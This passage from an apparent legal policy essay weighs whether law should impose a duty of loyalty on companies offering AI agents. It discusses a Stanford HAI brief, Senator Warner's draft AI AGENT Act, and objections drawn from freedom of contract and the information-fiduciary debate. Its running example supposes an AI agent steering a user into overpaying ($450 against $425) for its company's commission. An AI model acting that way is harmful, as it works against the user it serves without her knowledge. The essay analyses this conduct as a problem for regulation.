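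*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. It recommends that Congress impose the duty on companies that develop and offer AI agents. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering that materially undermines the user's interests, and get informed consent before using the user's data for anything outside the task. For certain high-stakes actions, they would also need the user's approval in advance.

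The brief treats disclosure as useful but inadequate, since a user may never see the options the agent rejected and may let it act without pausing. That is a good reason to regulate conduct as well as notices. But Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as health care and finance, so the law might not cover the $450 purchase at first. A company could also argue that overpaying by 6% isn't a material harm.

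Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which the brief describes, would go further by requiring providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and prohibiting an agent from behaviour that benefits it "to the detriment of the user". Buying at $450 seems to fit those words, but much would depend on whether and how a user could agree to such behaviour. The bill appeared in June 2026 and was still a discussion draft in August.

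### Freedom of contract and other objections

A defender of freedom of contract would say that some people want a disloyal assistant because it is cheaper. Suppose a loyal assistant costs $60 a year, while a free one is funded by commissions and makes its user overpay by an average of $3 on each of ten purchases a year. The free assistant leaves her $30 better off, so on this view it would be foolish to protect her from it.

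But if she overpaid by $25 each time, the free assistant would cost her $250, and she couldn't tell the two cases apart by using it. The argument supports letting informed people choose, which section 8.06 already allows, but not a clause that users don't know about. It also counts against making the duty impossible to waive, as Scholz would. DeMott describes loyalty as a "sticky" default, one that people can change but not easily. That seems the best model for AI assistants, since it blocks the unread clause but allows an honest free service.

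A more fundamental objection predates AI assistants. In the 2010s, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries" that owe their users duties similar to a doctor's. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of companies such as Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. They also doubted that a company can be loyal to people while it earns its money by helping advertisers influence them. In their view, strict enforcement of the duty would threaten that business model, while weak enforcement would achieve little and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as competition law.

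The objection about shareholders is easier to answer. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that companies in health care and finance owe duties to patients and clients as well as to shareholders. Directors also have to obey the law, including laws that reduce profits.

The objection about business models is harder. Marks accepts that the proposal for platforms failed, and attributes this to platforms lacking a defined purpose, real delegation by users and the kind of trust that fiduciary law protects. An assistant that someone sends to buy a phonograph has a purpose, and a judge can compare a price of $450 with one of $425. It is much harder to say what loyalty requires of an assistant that chats with someone about her marriage every evening, especially if longer conversations earn its company more. A company that depends on commissions also has the conflict Khan and Pozen describe, and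 a strict duty might force it to charge users instead. That would be a real drawback, though users could at least see the price.

Even a duty that no clause can waive may do little for users who can't enforce it. The person who paid $450 would have to discover the cheaper offer and then bring a claim over $25, alone if the terms include a class-action waiver. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude for similar reasons that private lawsuits would not be enough, and want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Congress could also keep class actions available for breaches of loyalty, much as it barred companies from forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration.
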